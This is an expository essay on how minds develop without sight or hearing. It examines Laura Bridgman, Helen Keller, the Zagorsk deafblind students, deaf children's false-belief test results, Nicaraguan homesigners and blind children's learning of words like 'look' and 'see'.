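Bridgman was not completely blind at first. Mussey, who examined her at seven, found her left eye destroyed, but she could tell where the windows were by day and was drawn to a lighted candle in the evening. She noticed white paper near her right eye, and a scarlet cloth seemed to make a slight impression on her. She couldn't see well enough to avoid walking into things. The New York Review of Books says she went totally blind at five, when she pierced the better eye on a spindle of her mother's spinning wheel. That can't be right if Mussey's report is accurate. The introduction to Lamson's book says she lost the last of her sight after she turned seven. So she had two years of ordinary sight and about five more in which she could tell light from dark.

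After Bridgman died in 1889, Henry Donaldson, a neurologist at Clark University, studied her brain to map the part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, that serves vision. Her left eye had failed at two and her right eye only in her eighth year, so he reasoned that the visual cortex opposite the left eye should have stopped growing sooner. In *The Extent of the Visual Cortex in Man*, Donaldson (1892) describes cutting the back of each hemisphere into 62 blocks, slicing and staining them, and measuring the thickness of the cortex about every five millimetres. An assistant who did not know the purpose of the study took the first measurements. Donaldson then covered the labels, shuffled the specimens and measured everything again.

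The cortex was thinner on the right in eight of the ten regions he compared. The largest difference was in the rear part of the angular gyrus, a fold towards the back of the brain. The cortex there averaged 2.63 millimetres on the right and 3.02 on the left, a difference of thirteen per cent. In groups of ordinary brains, the averages for the two sides differed by no more than about two per cent.

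Donaldson took the precautions a good modern experimenter would, but his inference is weaker than his measurements. He compared Bridgman's brain with group averages, and individual brains vary more than averages do. The smaller differences therefore mean little, although the thirteen per cent difference is harder to dismiss. He also assumed from the outset that lost vision had caused the thinning, so he didn't test whether it had. Each half of the brain receives signals from both eyes, so it is also unclear why losing one eye should affect one side so much more.

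If he was right, losing a sense alters how the brain grows, which would support the shaping claim at the level of tissue. We could infer very little about her mind from this, since she talked, prayed, sewed and quarrelled for half a century with the cortex he measured.

### Who wrote about her, and why

Howe's beliefs gave him a stake in what he found. As a Unitarian, he believed that people are born good and that a bad environment makes them sin, while most of his neighbours in Massachusetts were Calvinists, who believed that every child is born sinful. He also believed in phrenology, the theory that everyone has inborn faculties, such as language and moral sense, whose strength shows in bumps on the skull. A girl with a pure moral nature and almost no instruction would have supported both beliefs. In 1838 he had found it hard to say whether Bridgman had any sense of right and wrong apart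 from knowing what people around her would approve or reprove. Only a year later, he declared her sense of propriety and of right equal to that of other children, which was the conclusion he wanted.

Howe also hoped that Bridgman would arrive at the idea of God by herself, so he tried to keep religious teaching away from her. The New Republic's *The Marble Cell* points out that these experiments were incompatible, because he was teaching an inquisitive girl to communicate while trying to control what she learned. When he went abroad for a year and a half after his wedding in 1843, other people answered her questions. She eventually joined her parents' Baptist faith, to his great disappointment, and he never wrote the book about her that he had announced several times.

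The daily journals of Bridgman's teachers are more trustworthy than Howe's annual reports. The introduction to Lamson's book recommends the journals as a plain record of blunders and slow progress, written without a theory to defend. This is mostly fair, though Lamson had disagreed with Howe about when to begin Bridgman's religious education and so was not neutral on that subject. In one entry, a pupil's death reminds Bridgman that before she knew any language, she had touched a dead man's face and been afraid. Lamson thought this settled whether people can think without words. It is reasonable evidence that a child without language can be frightened and remember it years later. But Bridgman had been using words for four years by then, and could have added the thought when she told the story.

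Francis Lieber, a scholar who spent three months near the school and observed Laura Bridgman daily, was interested in her facial expressions and gestures as she talked. When something astonished her, she rounded her lips, spread her arms and turned up her palms. In *On the Vocal Sounds of Laura Bridgeman*, Lieber argues that she can't have copied such gestures because she had never perceived them in others. He overlooks her first two years, when she could still see, although it is hard to believe that those years explain all of her gestures. She also made a different sound for each person she knew, and her teachers counted between fifty and sixty of these sounds.

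Ernest Freeberg and Elisabeth Gitter, whose modern histories are reviewed in The New Republic, both distrust Howe's reports on Laura Bridgman. Freeberg shows where Howe embellished her progress, and doubts that one severely disabled person can settle questions about all of humanity. Gitter criticises Howe for idealising her, and describes a woman who stayed "witty, irritable, curious, demanding" through many disappointments. The New York Review of Books goes further and calls her a cipher, because nobody can now tell how much of her writing her teachers shaped. After Howe withdrew from her life, Bridgman was often miserable. She starved and injured herself, and thought of suicide.

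That scepticism is fair about her theology and her letters, but it goes too far about her character. Mussey, Howe, Lamson and Lieber wrote for different purposes, yet their accounts show the same curious, affectionate and wilful girl. Mussey's is especially useful because he saw her before Howe did and had no experiment to defend. By his account, she already loved clothes and company, shared readily with her brothers, and resented things keenly but briefly. If that is accurate, much of a personality can form with very little sight, no hearing and no real language.

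Her losses shaped her character too. The introduction to Lamson's book mentions the irritation of constantly having to work for what other people learn at a glance, and of having thoughts she could not communicate. It also quotes Sir James Mackintosh on James Mitchell, a Scottish boy born almost blind and deaf, who was prone to violent rages. Mackintosh blamed these partly on Mitchell's failed efforts to make himself understood, and partly on his never seeing or hearing other people's disapproval. A missing sense could plausibly affect temperament in this way, since most children learn to control their anger partly from the faces and voices around them.

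### Keller's memory of life before language

Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, and was about seven when Anne Sullivan came to teach her. Sullivan had been a pupil at Howe's school and had learned the manual alphabet to talk with Bridgman. She dropped Howe's formal lessons and spelled into Keller's hand from the start, much as parents talk to a baby who can't yet answer. Keller later earned a degree from Radcliffe College, published more than a dozen books and campaigned for socialism and women's suffrage.

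Some reviewers thought Keller's knowledge of the world was second-hand. *The Nation* called it "hearsay knowledge", and in 1929 another critic complained that she could not know what pink is. Her knowledge did have gaps. For example, nobody had told her that the sea is salty, and she found out the first time she plunged into it. But these complaints are about the content of some of her concepts, and are not evidence that she lacked a mind or a character of her own.

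Keller's account of her life before Sullivan arrived is more of a challenge. In *The World I Live In* (1908), the chapter "Before the Soul Dawn" describes that time as a kind of nothingness. Keller says she did not know she existed, had neither will nor intellect, and never looked forward to anything. She says she felt anger, satisfaction and desire, but did not think. Taken literally, this would mean that she hardly had a mind for five years.

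This is hard to take literally, because other memories of hers conflict with it. In the same chapter she recalls wanting ice cream. She had the taste on her tongue, felt the freezer turning in her hand, and made a sign that her mother understood. A child who imagines something absent and gets another person to fetch it is thinking by most people's standards. The New Republic quotes another recollection, in which someone gave her a hat and she understood that she was going out and skipped with pleasure. She was unsure whether to call this a thought or a "wordless sensation", but it was clearly anticipation.

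There are also general reasons to distrust such a memory. Keller wrote the chapter some twenty years after the events, after reading a great deal of philosophy and religion, and words like "will" and "intellect" are those of the adult writer. Not remembering any thoughts doesn't mean that she had none. She had also been wrong about her past before. At eleven she wrote a story called "The Frost King" that closely followed a published one. Somebody had probably read her the published story three years earlier, but she had no memory of hearing it. Her positive memories, like the ice cream, therefore deserve more weight than her denials. The memories of deaf people who recall thinking before they had a language present a similar difficulty.

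Even if Keller's bleakest description of her life before Sullivan came were correct, it would be evidence about language and company more than about the senses. She was just as blind and deaf afterward, so the change in her did not come from regaining sight or hearing.

### The Zagorsk school

Soviet psychologists drew nearly the opposite lesson from deafblindness. Howe thought that Bridgman's mind was complete and only needed a way out. Alexander Meshcheryakov, who taught deafblind children at a boarding school in Zagorsk, near Moscow, thought that a deafblind child had no human mind yet and that other people had to help create it. As Bakhurst and Padden (1991) explain in *The Meshcheryakov Experiment*, he belonged to a school of psychology that located mental life in socially meaningful activity, above all communication. So his teaching started with everyday tasks. An adult would hold the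 child's hand around a spoon, guide it to the mouth, and help less as the child began to take over.

Meshcheryakov's friend Evald Ilyenkov, a Marxist philosopher, described the untaught deafblind child as a "human plant" that would not reach for food half a metre away. In 1977 four of Meshcheryakov's pupils graduated in psychology from Moscow University. Ilyenkov presented them as proof that education can build a mind of the highest order in a child who had none. He thought biology supplied only simple bodily needs, and that no mind would have arisen by itself.

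Bakhurst and Padden, citing Meshcheryakov's own book, note that three of the four had not been blind and deaf from birth or infancy. The philosopher David Dubrovsky (2018) goes further in *Феномен слепоглухоты* ("The Phenomenon of Deafblindness"), saying that all four lost their sight and hearing fairly late, when they could already speak. Two of them kept some sight and the other two some hearing. Yuri Lerner came to Zagorsk at seventeen after three years at an ordinary school, and Alexander Suvorov travelled around Moscow by himself on public transport. If all four had reached university level without ever having seen or heard, they would have refuted the claim that a mind needs at least one of these two senses.

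Dubrovsky is not a neutral witness. He had argued with Ilyenkov in print since 1968 about whether genes help to form personality, and he ran into trouble with the Communist Party for calling the Zagorsk claims a falsification. One of his sources is an unnamed teacher of the four, though he also consulted the records of the institute that supervised their education. His account and Bakhurst and Padden's leave some doubt about the fourth student, but they agree on enough to show that the four cases do not test what happens without any early sight or hearing. Suvorov's admirers still maintain, in *Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist*, that the four confirmed Meshcheryakov's and Ilyenkov's theories. The four did confirm that deafblind people can do demanding academic work if taught well.

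Meshcheryakov answered this objection by claiming that a child who loses sight and hearing early also loses earlier habits and falls back to the same starting point as a child born deafblind. That may happen to some children, but it plainly didn't happen to Lerner. Nor does the claim fit Bridgman, who at seven, with no professional teaching, was setting the table and giving away her fruit. The claim doesn't fit Samuel Eames either, another New Hampshire boy, who became deaf and blind at about two. His doctor reported that he had taken the nuts off his father's wagon and, when somebody caught him, put every one back in its proper place.

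A follower of Meshcheryakov could reply that Eames's and Bridgman's families had already been teaching them informally, through shared activity. This is a reasonable defence of the social theory, but it gives up the picture of the untaught child as a "human plant". Bakhurst and Padden themselves call that picture a theoretical construction, since few of Meshcheryakov's pupils had grown up without some help of this kind, and much of his evidence came from parents' recollections. Meshcheryakov also held that deafblind children must learn from others even to smile, which is hard to reconcile with Lieber's observations of Bridgman.

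### Deafblind from birth

Marie Heurtin, a French girl, is a better test than any of the Zagorsk four. *Awakening to Life* (Meshcheryakov, 1974) reports that she was deafblind from birth and at nine behaved "like a wild animal". A school for deaf children and then a school for blind children sent her away, and she ended up in an isolation ward of a mental hospital, classed as an idiot. Specialists later established that her brain was normal and that she could learn. The table compares her with the others.

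| Person | Loss of sight and hearing | Other resources | What the person could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laura Bridgman | Just after two; some light until seven | Acute touch; weak taste and smell | Conversed, read and wrote |
| Helen Keller | Nineteen months | Touch, taste and smell | University degree; more than a dozen books |
| Julia Brace | Four years and five months | Acute touch and smell; had begun to read | Recognised people's belongings; had not learned written names for things by 1838 |
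| Samuel Eames | About two | Touch and smell; signs within the family | Solved practical problems |
| James Mitchell | Almost complete from birth | Faint sight and hearing; acute smell and taste | Understood other people's needs; learned no formal language |
| Marie Heurtin | From birth | Touch | Responded to teaching after the age of nine |

Mitchell's case shows how much a person can do without a formal language and with very little sight or hearing. He once hurt his foot and rested it on a small stool while it healed. More than a year later, a servant boy he played with had to stay in a chair. Mitchell examined him, found the bandages on his foot, went up to the attic, picked out the same stool from among other furniture and gently placed the boy's foot on it. To do this he had to remember his own injury, connect it with the boy's and want to help. He may have used his faint sight and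 hearing, but he probably relied mostly on touch.

Heurtin's case is evidence against the view that a mind needs either sight or hearing to develop. But it is only one case, and Meshcheryakov describes it briefly and second-hand, in support of a theory. It would also have been difficult to rule out a little sight or hearing in her first months. Her wildness before anyone taught her is not evidence for that view, because she had lacked a usable language as well as sight and hearing, and her teachers could supply only the language.

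Other children who are deafblind from birth have developed much less, but the cause is often uncertain. Bakhurst and Padden list rubella infection before birth among the causes of deafblindness, and stress that some of these children also have brain damage or other disabilities. When such a child does not learn to communicate, the cause may be the missing senses, the brain damage, or late or absent teaching. The case of a child who does learn, as Heurtin did, is much easier to interpret.

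## Deaf people who grew up without language

Deafness on its own presents the same problem of interpretation, but researchers can do more about it. When deaf children differ from hearing ones, the cause may be the missing sound or the missing language. About 5 to 10 per cent of deaf children have signing deaf parents, according to Gagne and Coppola (2017), *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*. The rest have hearing parents who don't know a sign language, and few of these parents become fluent in one. Hearing aids help, as do cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve directly. But these devices do not fully restore hearing, and even babies diagnosed as deaf at birth usually wait months for them, according to Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*. Researchers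 call the resulting lack of access to language "language deprivation".

Deaf children of signing parents make it possible to separate the effects of deafness from the effects of missing language. They may hear as little as other deaf children, but people talk to them from birth in a language they can see. If deafness itself causes some difference, these native signers should show it. If missing language causes it, they should resemble hearing children, and the difference should appear in late signers, deaf children who have hearing parents and learn to sign only later in childhood.

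### Memories of thinking before language

Before anyone made such comparisons, the evidence about thinking without language came mainly from deaf people's memories. Melville Ballard, who taught at the national college for deaf students in Washington, had lost his hearing in infancy and did not start school until he was nearly eleven. Until then he communicated with his family through gestures, mostly about the daily routine at home. When he was eight or nine, on business trips with his father, he began to wonder how the world had come into being. He knew that people, animals and plants came from earlier ones, so he wondered where the first ones had come from. Passing a huge old stump, he considered whether the first man might have risen out of it, but he dismissed the idea as absurd because the stump was the remains of a tree that must once have been small itself. He also believed that the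 sun went into a hole in the west every evening and travelled back through a tube in the earth.

Theophilus d'Estrella was born deaf in San Francisco. The biographical entry *d'Estrella, Theophilus Hope* records that in 1860 he became the first pupil of the California School for the Deaf, where he later taught. He remembered that before he had any language, he thought a strong man behind the hills threw the sun up each morning and caught it in the evening. He also remembered coming to feel that his thefts were wrong.

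The psychologist William James quoted Ballard at length and in 1892 devoted an article to d'Estrella. He concluded that a deaf man can combine images of touch and sight into a system of thought as effective and rational as a speaker's. James thought the kind of imagery hardly matters if the train of thought reaches the same conclusion.

Ludwig Wittgenstein questions Ballard's account in section 342 of *Philosophical Investigations*, asking whether Ballard can be sure that he has correctly translated his wordless thought into words. He calls such recollections "a queer memory phenomenon" and says he does not know what they show about the man's past, though he doesn't accuse Ballard of misremembering.

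Wittgenstein's doubt is separate from the worry, which Keller's memoir also raises, that an educated adult may read later ideas back into childhood. The tube in the earth is some evidence against that, because no teacher would have given him the idea. But it does not resolve Wittgenstein's doubt. A boy who stares at a stump and feels puzzled may be wondering about something much vaguer than "How came the world into being?", and if he has no way to express the question, it is hard to say what would make one wording of it right and another wrong.

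Wittgenstein did not claim that people without words cannot think. A few sections earlier, he imagines a man who tests the point of his pen, makes a face and goes on writing with a gesture of resignation. An onlooker could reasonably put the man's thought into words, because his actions and the situation make it clear. By this standard, James Mitchell fetching the footstool for the injured servant boy is better evidence than Ballard's cosmology, because Mitchell's thought showed in what he did at the time. Ballard's and d'Estrella's accounts make it likely that a child without a conventional language can be curious about distant things, but they cannot show how exact such thoughts are. Ballard also had some means of communication, since his family understood his gestures.

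### A test of what other people believe

Psychologists have mostly looked at a narrower ability, called theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and perceptions to others. Their usual test is whether a child understands that somebody can believe something false. In the best-known version the experimenter acts out a story with dolls:

1. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves.
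2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble.
4. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story.

A child who answers "in the box" is giving the marble's actual location. To answer correctly, "in the basket", the child must separate Sally's belief about where the marble is from their own knowledge. Hearing children generally pass at about four, according to *False belief understanding in deaf children* (2024).

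*Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews three decades of work that began with Peterson and Siegal in 1995. Peterson and Siegal gave two versions of the task to 26 Australian children with severe or profound deafness, through an interpreter who used signs and speech together. The children's average age was ten years and seven months, and their non-verbal intelligence was in the normal range, but only 35 per cent passed both versions. They did about as well as autistic children in earlier research. However, the two children whose parents were deaf and signed did well.

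Two children are too few to prove much, so in 1999 Peterson and Siegal compared larger groups on three tasks. One was the Sally-Anne task. In another, the child finds pencils in a sweets container and has to say what a friend who sees only the closed container will expect to find inside. In the third, a mother doll goes to find ribbons to match a girl's yellow dress. While she is away, the girl changes her dress, and the child has to say which ribbons the mother will bring.

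| Group | Number of children | Average age | Average number of tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf, with a signing deaf relative at home (native signers) | 11 | 10 years 3 months | 2.73 |
| Deaf, hearing family, using speech; moderate to severe loss | 14 | 9 years 2 months | 2.21 |
| Deaf, hearing family, learned to sign late | 34 | 9 years 4 months | 1.44 |
| Autistic | 22 | 9 years 6 months | 1.59 |
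| Hearing preschoolers | 21 | 4 years 6 months | 2.52 |

The native signers did about as well as the hearing children and nearly twice as well as the late signers. But the hearing children were less than half the native signers' age, so this comparison doesn't show whether native signers develop the ability on time or only catch up by age ten. Teachers also rated the three deaf groups about equal in language ability, which is odd. Perhaps the five-point scale was too coarse to show real differences. Or the late signers may have become fluent by then but had fewer years of conversation than the others.

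Later studies answer the objection about age. Schick, Villiers and Hoffmeister (2007), in *Language and theory of mind*, tested theory of mind in 176 deaf children aged from nearly four to just over eight. Those with deaf parents kept pace with hearing children of the same age, while those with hearing parents were significantly behind, whether they used spoken English or American Sign Language. This suggests that the delay comes from learning any language late, not from signing.

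### Whether the test is unfair to late signers

A child who knows little language may fail because she doesn't understand the question. Control questions such as "Where is the marble?" only partly guard against this, because "Where will Sally look?" is harder to understand. Researchers have therefore tried tasks that need hardly any language, and *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reports that deaf children's language skills predict their success on these tasks too.

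Other researchers ask no questions. They show children a scene in which a character has a false belief and record where the children look in anticipation of what the character will do. Meristo and Strid used this method with nine native signers, whose average age was a little over four, thirteen slightly older deaf children of hearing parents, and 24 hearing children. The native signers and the hearing children anticipated correctly more often than chance, but the deaf children of hearing parents did not. Those children had cochlear implants and the native signers used no hearing device, so among the deaf children, the group with better access to sound did worse. This is the opposite of what one would expect if deafness itself caused the delay.

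In a looking test with still younger children, ten deaf toddlers of hearing parents did as well as ten hearing toddlers when a character's belief was true, but worse when it was false. All were around two, an age at which few children talk about beliefs. Psychologists dispute what looking tests measure, and whether they measure the same ability as the questions about Sally. With groups this small, these results are most useful as a check on the other results, with which they agree.

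Native signers differ from late signers in more than language. Deaf parents know from their own lives how to raise a deaf child, while hearing parents may be anxious and unprepared. A study of 61 children in Estonia and Sweden, which Meristo and Surian also describe, partly addresses this problem by comparing two groups of Estonian children who all had deaf parents and had signed since birth. Those at a school that taught in both sign language and speech did as well as hearing children. Those at a school that taught through speech, often relying on lipreading, did worse. The groups had only eleven and thirteen children, and families may have chosen the schools for reasons that also affected the results. Still, the difference suggests that a language at home is not always enough, and that children also need people to talk to during the rest of the day.

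The two main explanations of how language helps involve conversation and grammar. According to the first, children can't see beliefs and learn about them largely because other people mention them. Ruffman and colleagues (2002) found that hearing children whose mothers used more words like "think", "know" and "hope" when discussing a picture book did better on such tasks later. According to the second, grammar gives children a way to represent a mistaken belief. "Sally thinks that the marble is in the basket" can be true even when the marble is somewhere else, and a child who has mastered this construction can use it to represent Sally's mistake. In deaf children, both vocabulary and understanding of such sentences predict success, so the evidence doesn't clearly favour either explanation. The two are also hard to separate because families that talk a lot about what people think also use many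 sentences of this kind.

### How long the delay lasts

Many late signers catch up at least partly. Russell, Hosie and colleagues tested deaf children aged four to sixteen who had grown up around spoken language (*The development of theory of mind in deaf children*). Those aged thirteen to sixteen passed theory-of-mind tests significantly more often than the younger children.

Harder tests still show differences in some adults. Marschark and colleagues gave 94 deaf university students problems involving sarcasm, bluffing and beliefs about beliefs, and the deaf students scored below hearing students. According to *The Interplay Between Theory of Mind and Social Emotional Functioning in Adolescents*, the researchers thought language was an unlikely explanation because these students had the language skills to enter university. This is the best evidence that deafness itself might matter, but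 it's not very strong. Students who have good language at twenty may not have had it at three, and very few of these students had parents who signed. Sarcasm may also be an unfair test, since hearing people often recognise it by tone of voice.

Brain imaging has found similar effects of late exposure to language. In adults, the right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear, responds more to stories about what people think than to other stories. Richardson and colleagues (2020) scanned 33 children aged four to twelve, all fluent in American Sign Language, while they watched signed stories. Twelve were deaf children who had first encountered the language late, some as late as age seven. In these children, the region was less specialised for stories about thoughts than in native signers of the same age, and resembled that of younger children who had used language for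 a similar length of time. The region's development therefore seems to depend partly on how long a child has had a language, not only on age.

Campbell and colleagues found something similar in vocabulary. They matched toddlers who had learned American Sign Language from birth with late learners who knew about as many words. The early learners were 26 months old on average and the late learners 38 months, but the late learners had been seeing sign language for only about 22 months, so they had not learned words more slowly once they were exposed to it.

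Being unable to hear does affect the brain, and perhaps some perceptual skills. Gagne and Coppola mention that deaf people can be better than hearing people at noticing motion at the edge of vision. They also cite research on the superior temporal cortex, a strip along the side of the brain that includes areas for hearing. In deaf people, sign language seems to reorganise this strip on the left side, and the absence of sound seems to reorganise it on the right. But most of what looked like an effect of deafness on understanding false beliefs is probably an effect of late or missing language.

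### Nicaragua

Even the late signers in these studies had some language and schooling. To find people with very little of either, researchers went to Nicaragua. Until the late 1970s, deaf people there had no common sign language. Then a school for special education in Managua expanded, and the deaf children it brought together began to create one from their gestures. Linguists call these children the first cohort of Nicaraguan Sign Language. Later cohorts learned the language from them and developed it further.

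Pyers and Senghas (2009) compared older signers with younger ones, who had learned a more developed form of the language. They gave both groups a false-belief task that used pictures and few words, and counted how often each group used signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. The older signers used few such signs and tended to fail the task, even though they were adults with a lifetime of dealing with other people. Over the next two years, some of them learned more of these signs and also did better on the task. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between groups, because the same people changed, and it suggests that adults can still acquire the ability to understand false beliefs. But only a few people took part, and spending more time with younger signers may have helped them in other ways.

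Some deaf Nicaraguans never joined this community because they live too far from the school or their families are too poor. They communicate with hearing relatives and neighbours through their own gesture systems, called homesign. Gagne and Coppola tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35, who had spent an average of half a year in school. They compared them with six signers of the first cohort and a group of hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling. They included the hearing speakers to separate the effects of language from those of education, because most deaf Nicaraguans with either one acquired both together.

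The tasks increased in difficulty. In the simplest, the experimenter and the participant sat facing each other with two pictures back to back between them, so that one saw a cat and the other a cap. All the participants could say what the experimenter saw. The homesigners did as well as the other groups at working out how an object looks from someone else's position, and on the false-photograph task, which requires remembering that a photograph of a scene stays the same after somebody changes the scene. But they did worse than both other groups on false belief, even though the task required little language.

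The false-photograph task resembles the false-belief task in most respects. Both involve a record of how things were that no longer matches how things are, but the record is a photograph in the first task and a person's belief in the second. The homesigners passed the photograph task, so their trouble with belief is unlikely to be a general failure to understand the procedure or to hold two versions of a scene in mind. Decades of watching other people had evidently not made up for the lack of conversation.

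However, the result comes from only four people, and members of the other two groups also sometimes failed. The unschooled Spanish speakers had heard a full language all their lives, so failing this kind of test does not always indicate language deprivation. Some of the difficulty may come from how strange the test is to people without schooling.

### What adults without a language can do

Homesigners who fail to predict where somebody will look for an object can still want company and get it, so the failure does not show that they have no idea of other minds. Gagne and Coppola describe them as sociable with friends and strangers, with none of the social difficulties of autism. They keep up relationships with relatives and neighbours who only partly understand their gestures. Their homesign has some of the structure of a full language, including regular ways of building and ordering gestures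 and the grammatical role of subject, although nobody taught them this structure.

Their difficulty with number is more specific. Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied homesigners in Nicaragua who lived among people who counted. The homesigners used their fingers to communicate quantities, but for more than three objects they often held up only roughly the right number. They also made mistakes when matching one set of objects with another of the same size. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, take this as evidence that number words are a tool that very few individuals could invent for themselves but almost anyone can learn. Condillac's imagined statue also lost count after three, but it had only the sense of smell, whereas the homesigners could see the objects they were counting.

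Susan Schaller's *A Man Without Words* (1991) describes an adult who grew up without language. Schaller, a sign-language interpreter in Los Angeles, met a deaf Mexican man in his twenties whom she calls Ildefonso. He had supported himself by working but did not know that things had names. When she signed to him, he copied her, so she stopped addressing him and acted out lessons with an imaginary pupil. After some days he suddenly understood, wept, and began asking for the names of everything around him. He learned simple arithmetic quickly. Later he introduced her to other deaf men without a language, who told each other stories in mime.

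This is one teacher's report of one man, and no independent researcher tested Ildefonso before he learned to sign. The scene in which he grasps that things have names closely resembles famous turning points in Bridgman's and Keller's lives, and the resemblance may have influenced how Schaller remembered it. The less dramatic parts are easier to trust, partly because they agree with the research on homesigners. He had crossed a border, held jobs and made friends, all of which take planning and some judgement of other people.

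### Whether thinking needs language

These adults are strong evidence against the view that having a mind requires a conventional language. They remember, plan and choose their friends, and nothing in the reports suggests that they lack personalities. A defender of the view could reply that homesign is enough of a language, but this weakens the view considerably, because it allows people to create the language they supposedly need in order to think.

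The evidence better fits the view that language enables people to understand false beliefs than the view that it is part of that understanding. Language, or the conversation it makes possible, helps people acquire the ability, but they can apparently keep it without language. Lupyan and colleagues note that adults who develop aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, show no pronounced problems with theory of mind. If language were part of this kind of reasoning, losing language should damage the reasoning too. Language may not be strictly necessary even for acquiring the ability, because infants seem to pass some looking tests before they can speak. Perhaps they have an early form of it that conversation makes more explicit and reliable.

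Fedorenko and colleagues go further and argue that language is a tool for communication, not for thought. Brain scans show that the areas active when people read or listen to sentences show little activity during arithmetic and during non-verbal tasks about other people's minds. Lupyan and colleagues reply that this shows only how the mature brain handles these tasks. A skill can depend on language while it develops and later rely on other brain areas, as the comparison of late signers with aphasic adults would suggest.

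They also argue that language continues to play a role in some kinds of thinking. People with aphasia can have trouble with reasoning problems that involve no words, and with seeing that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. A stroke rarely damages language alone, so these difficulties could come from injury to neighbouring tissue. But healthy people also find it harder to learn rules or attend to a single feature when an experiment temporarily interferes with their language, and a stroke can't explain that. Language may be part of how speaking and signing people do tasks like these, and homesigners may have to do them in some other way.

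Language can reach a child through hearing, sight or, as with Bridgman, touch, but it has to come through some sense. A person born with no senses would therefore have no language, and no company either. If, as Chalmers expects, such a person never came to think, the lack of sensation might not be the only reason.

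## How children born blind develop

Most children born blind hear a full language from birth, so language deprivation, which explains much about deaf children, can't explain how blind children differ from sighted ones. Their early years are therefore a better test of how a missing sense affects a developing mind. According to *The Structural Sources of Verb Meanings* (Gleitman, 1990), John Locke held that a blind person could learn what "statue" and "sweet" mean, but not "picture", "see" or "red", because the ideas behind those words come only through the eye. Early educational psychologists similarly assumed that words for colour and light meant nothing to the blind people who used them, and called these words "verbalisms" (Bedny et al., 2019).

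### What "look" meant to Kelli

Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, followed three blind children from about eighteen months to five years of age. The children's speech was mildly delayed at first but then developed normally. At about thirty months they were saying "look" and "see", often as early as sighted children do. To find out what the words meant to them, the researchers gave instructions to one of the children, Kelli, when she was three, and the same kinds of instructions to four blindfolded sighted three-year-olds.

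| Instruction | Kelli | Blindfolded sighted children |
|---|---|---|
| "Touch the table" | Tapped or banged it | Tapped or banged it |
| "Look at the table" | Kept her head still and felt all over its surfaces | Turned their covered eyes towards it |
| "Look up!" | Searched the space above her with her hands | Turned their faces upwards |

When the experimenters told Kelli to touch the table but not look at it, she banged it. When they said she could now look, she explored it with her hands. The sighted children couldn't make sense of being told to look at the table with their hands. They turned their covered eyes to it again and did something pointless with their hands, such as pressing their palms together. Landau and Gleitman concluded that to all the children, "look" meant exploring something with the sense they mainly used to find out about objects.

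Kelli also knew that other people's looking differs from her own. When asked to let her mother touch a toy, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. To show her mother the back of her trousers, she turned around, whichever way she had been facing. When asked to keep her mother from seeing an object, she put her own body between them. Touch doesn't work in these ways, so she can't simply have taken "see" to mean "feel".

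Her knowledge of colour was more limited. Gleitman reports that blind children of four and five know that only physical objects have colours. They thought a cow might be green but an idea couldn't be, because "it's only in your head". When they had to say what colour something was, they asked for help. One child explained that the flowers in the woods were pink "because we name them pink". They didn't mistake colour for a property they could feel, such as size, although their experience would have allowed that guess. They had some structural knowledge of colour, in that they knew what kind of thing has it, but they didn't know what colour is.

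Such detailed results come from very few children. Murphy (1987), in *A blind child's meaning for look*, repeated the test with a totally blind boy of three, who also explored things with his hands when asked to look at them. Results from two children are enough to refute Locke's prediction that no blind person could learn the word "see", but they provide little evidence about what most blind children know at three.

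### How she could have learned it

Kelli probably did not learn to use "look" for exploring by hand just because her mother said it when there was something within reach. In videotapes of the two of them, Landau and Gleitman found 248 uses of common verbs in 1,640 utterances, all from before Kelli used these verbs herself. They noted each time whether the object under discussion was close enough for her to touch. The object was within reach for more than 95 per cent of the uses of "put", "give" and "hold", but only 72 per cent for "look" and 39 per cent for "see". If Kelli had relied on nearness alone, "hold" would have been a better candidate than "look" for exploring by hand.

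Grammar gave the child clues to verb meanings that the situation did not. Among the common verbs, her mother used only "look" and "see" with a whole clause, as in "Let's see if Granny's home". "Let's put if Granny's home" is ungrammatical. A verb that takes a clause can be about an event or a fact, which a person can perceive but cannot put somewhere. Landau and Gleitman showed that grammar and the nearness of objects were together enough to distinguish all the common verbs in the recordings from one another.

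This shows that the information was available to Kelli, but it doesn't show that she used it. Still, she couldn't have learned from her own senses alone that seeing works at a distance. She most likely learned it from other people's talk, along with how they behaved when she showed or hid things.

Older blind children do well even on colours. *Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* (Chauvey, Hatwell and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in which Susanna Millar read pairs of words such as "snow" and "black" to blind and sighted children aged eight to thirteen and asked whether they went together. The blind children made errors on 4 per cent of the pairs and the sighted children on 2 per cent. The blind children's errors came from the youngest. From the age of ten, blind children did as well as sighted children, though they took longer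 to reject a wrong pair. Millar also pointed out that people understand the word "dragon" without having seen one, which is another reason to reject the charge that blind children's words for things they cannot see are empty.

### Vocabulary in the first years

Kelli may have been unusually quick. Most studies of blind toddlers' vocabulary had fewer than ten children, partly because blindness from birth often comes with other disabilities. The studies disagreed about whether there was a delay. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, by Campbell, Casillas and Bergelson, has the largest sample, with 40 children aged 7 to 57 months who could perceive light at most and had no other diagnosis. Parents ticked the words their child said on a standard checklist. The researchers then used data on 6,574 sighted children to work out the age at which an average sighted child reaches the same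 score.

The blind children were 7.2 months behind on average, but they ranged from eleven months ahead of the average sighted child to more than 44 months behind. About a fifth were ahead, whereas half of sighted children should be. Children who could perceive some light were about five months behind and those who perceived none were about twelve months behind, but the groups were small and this difference could be due to chance.

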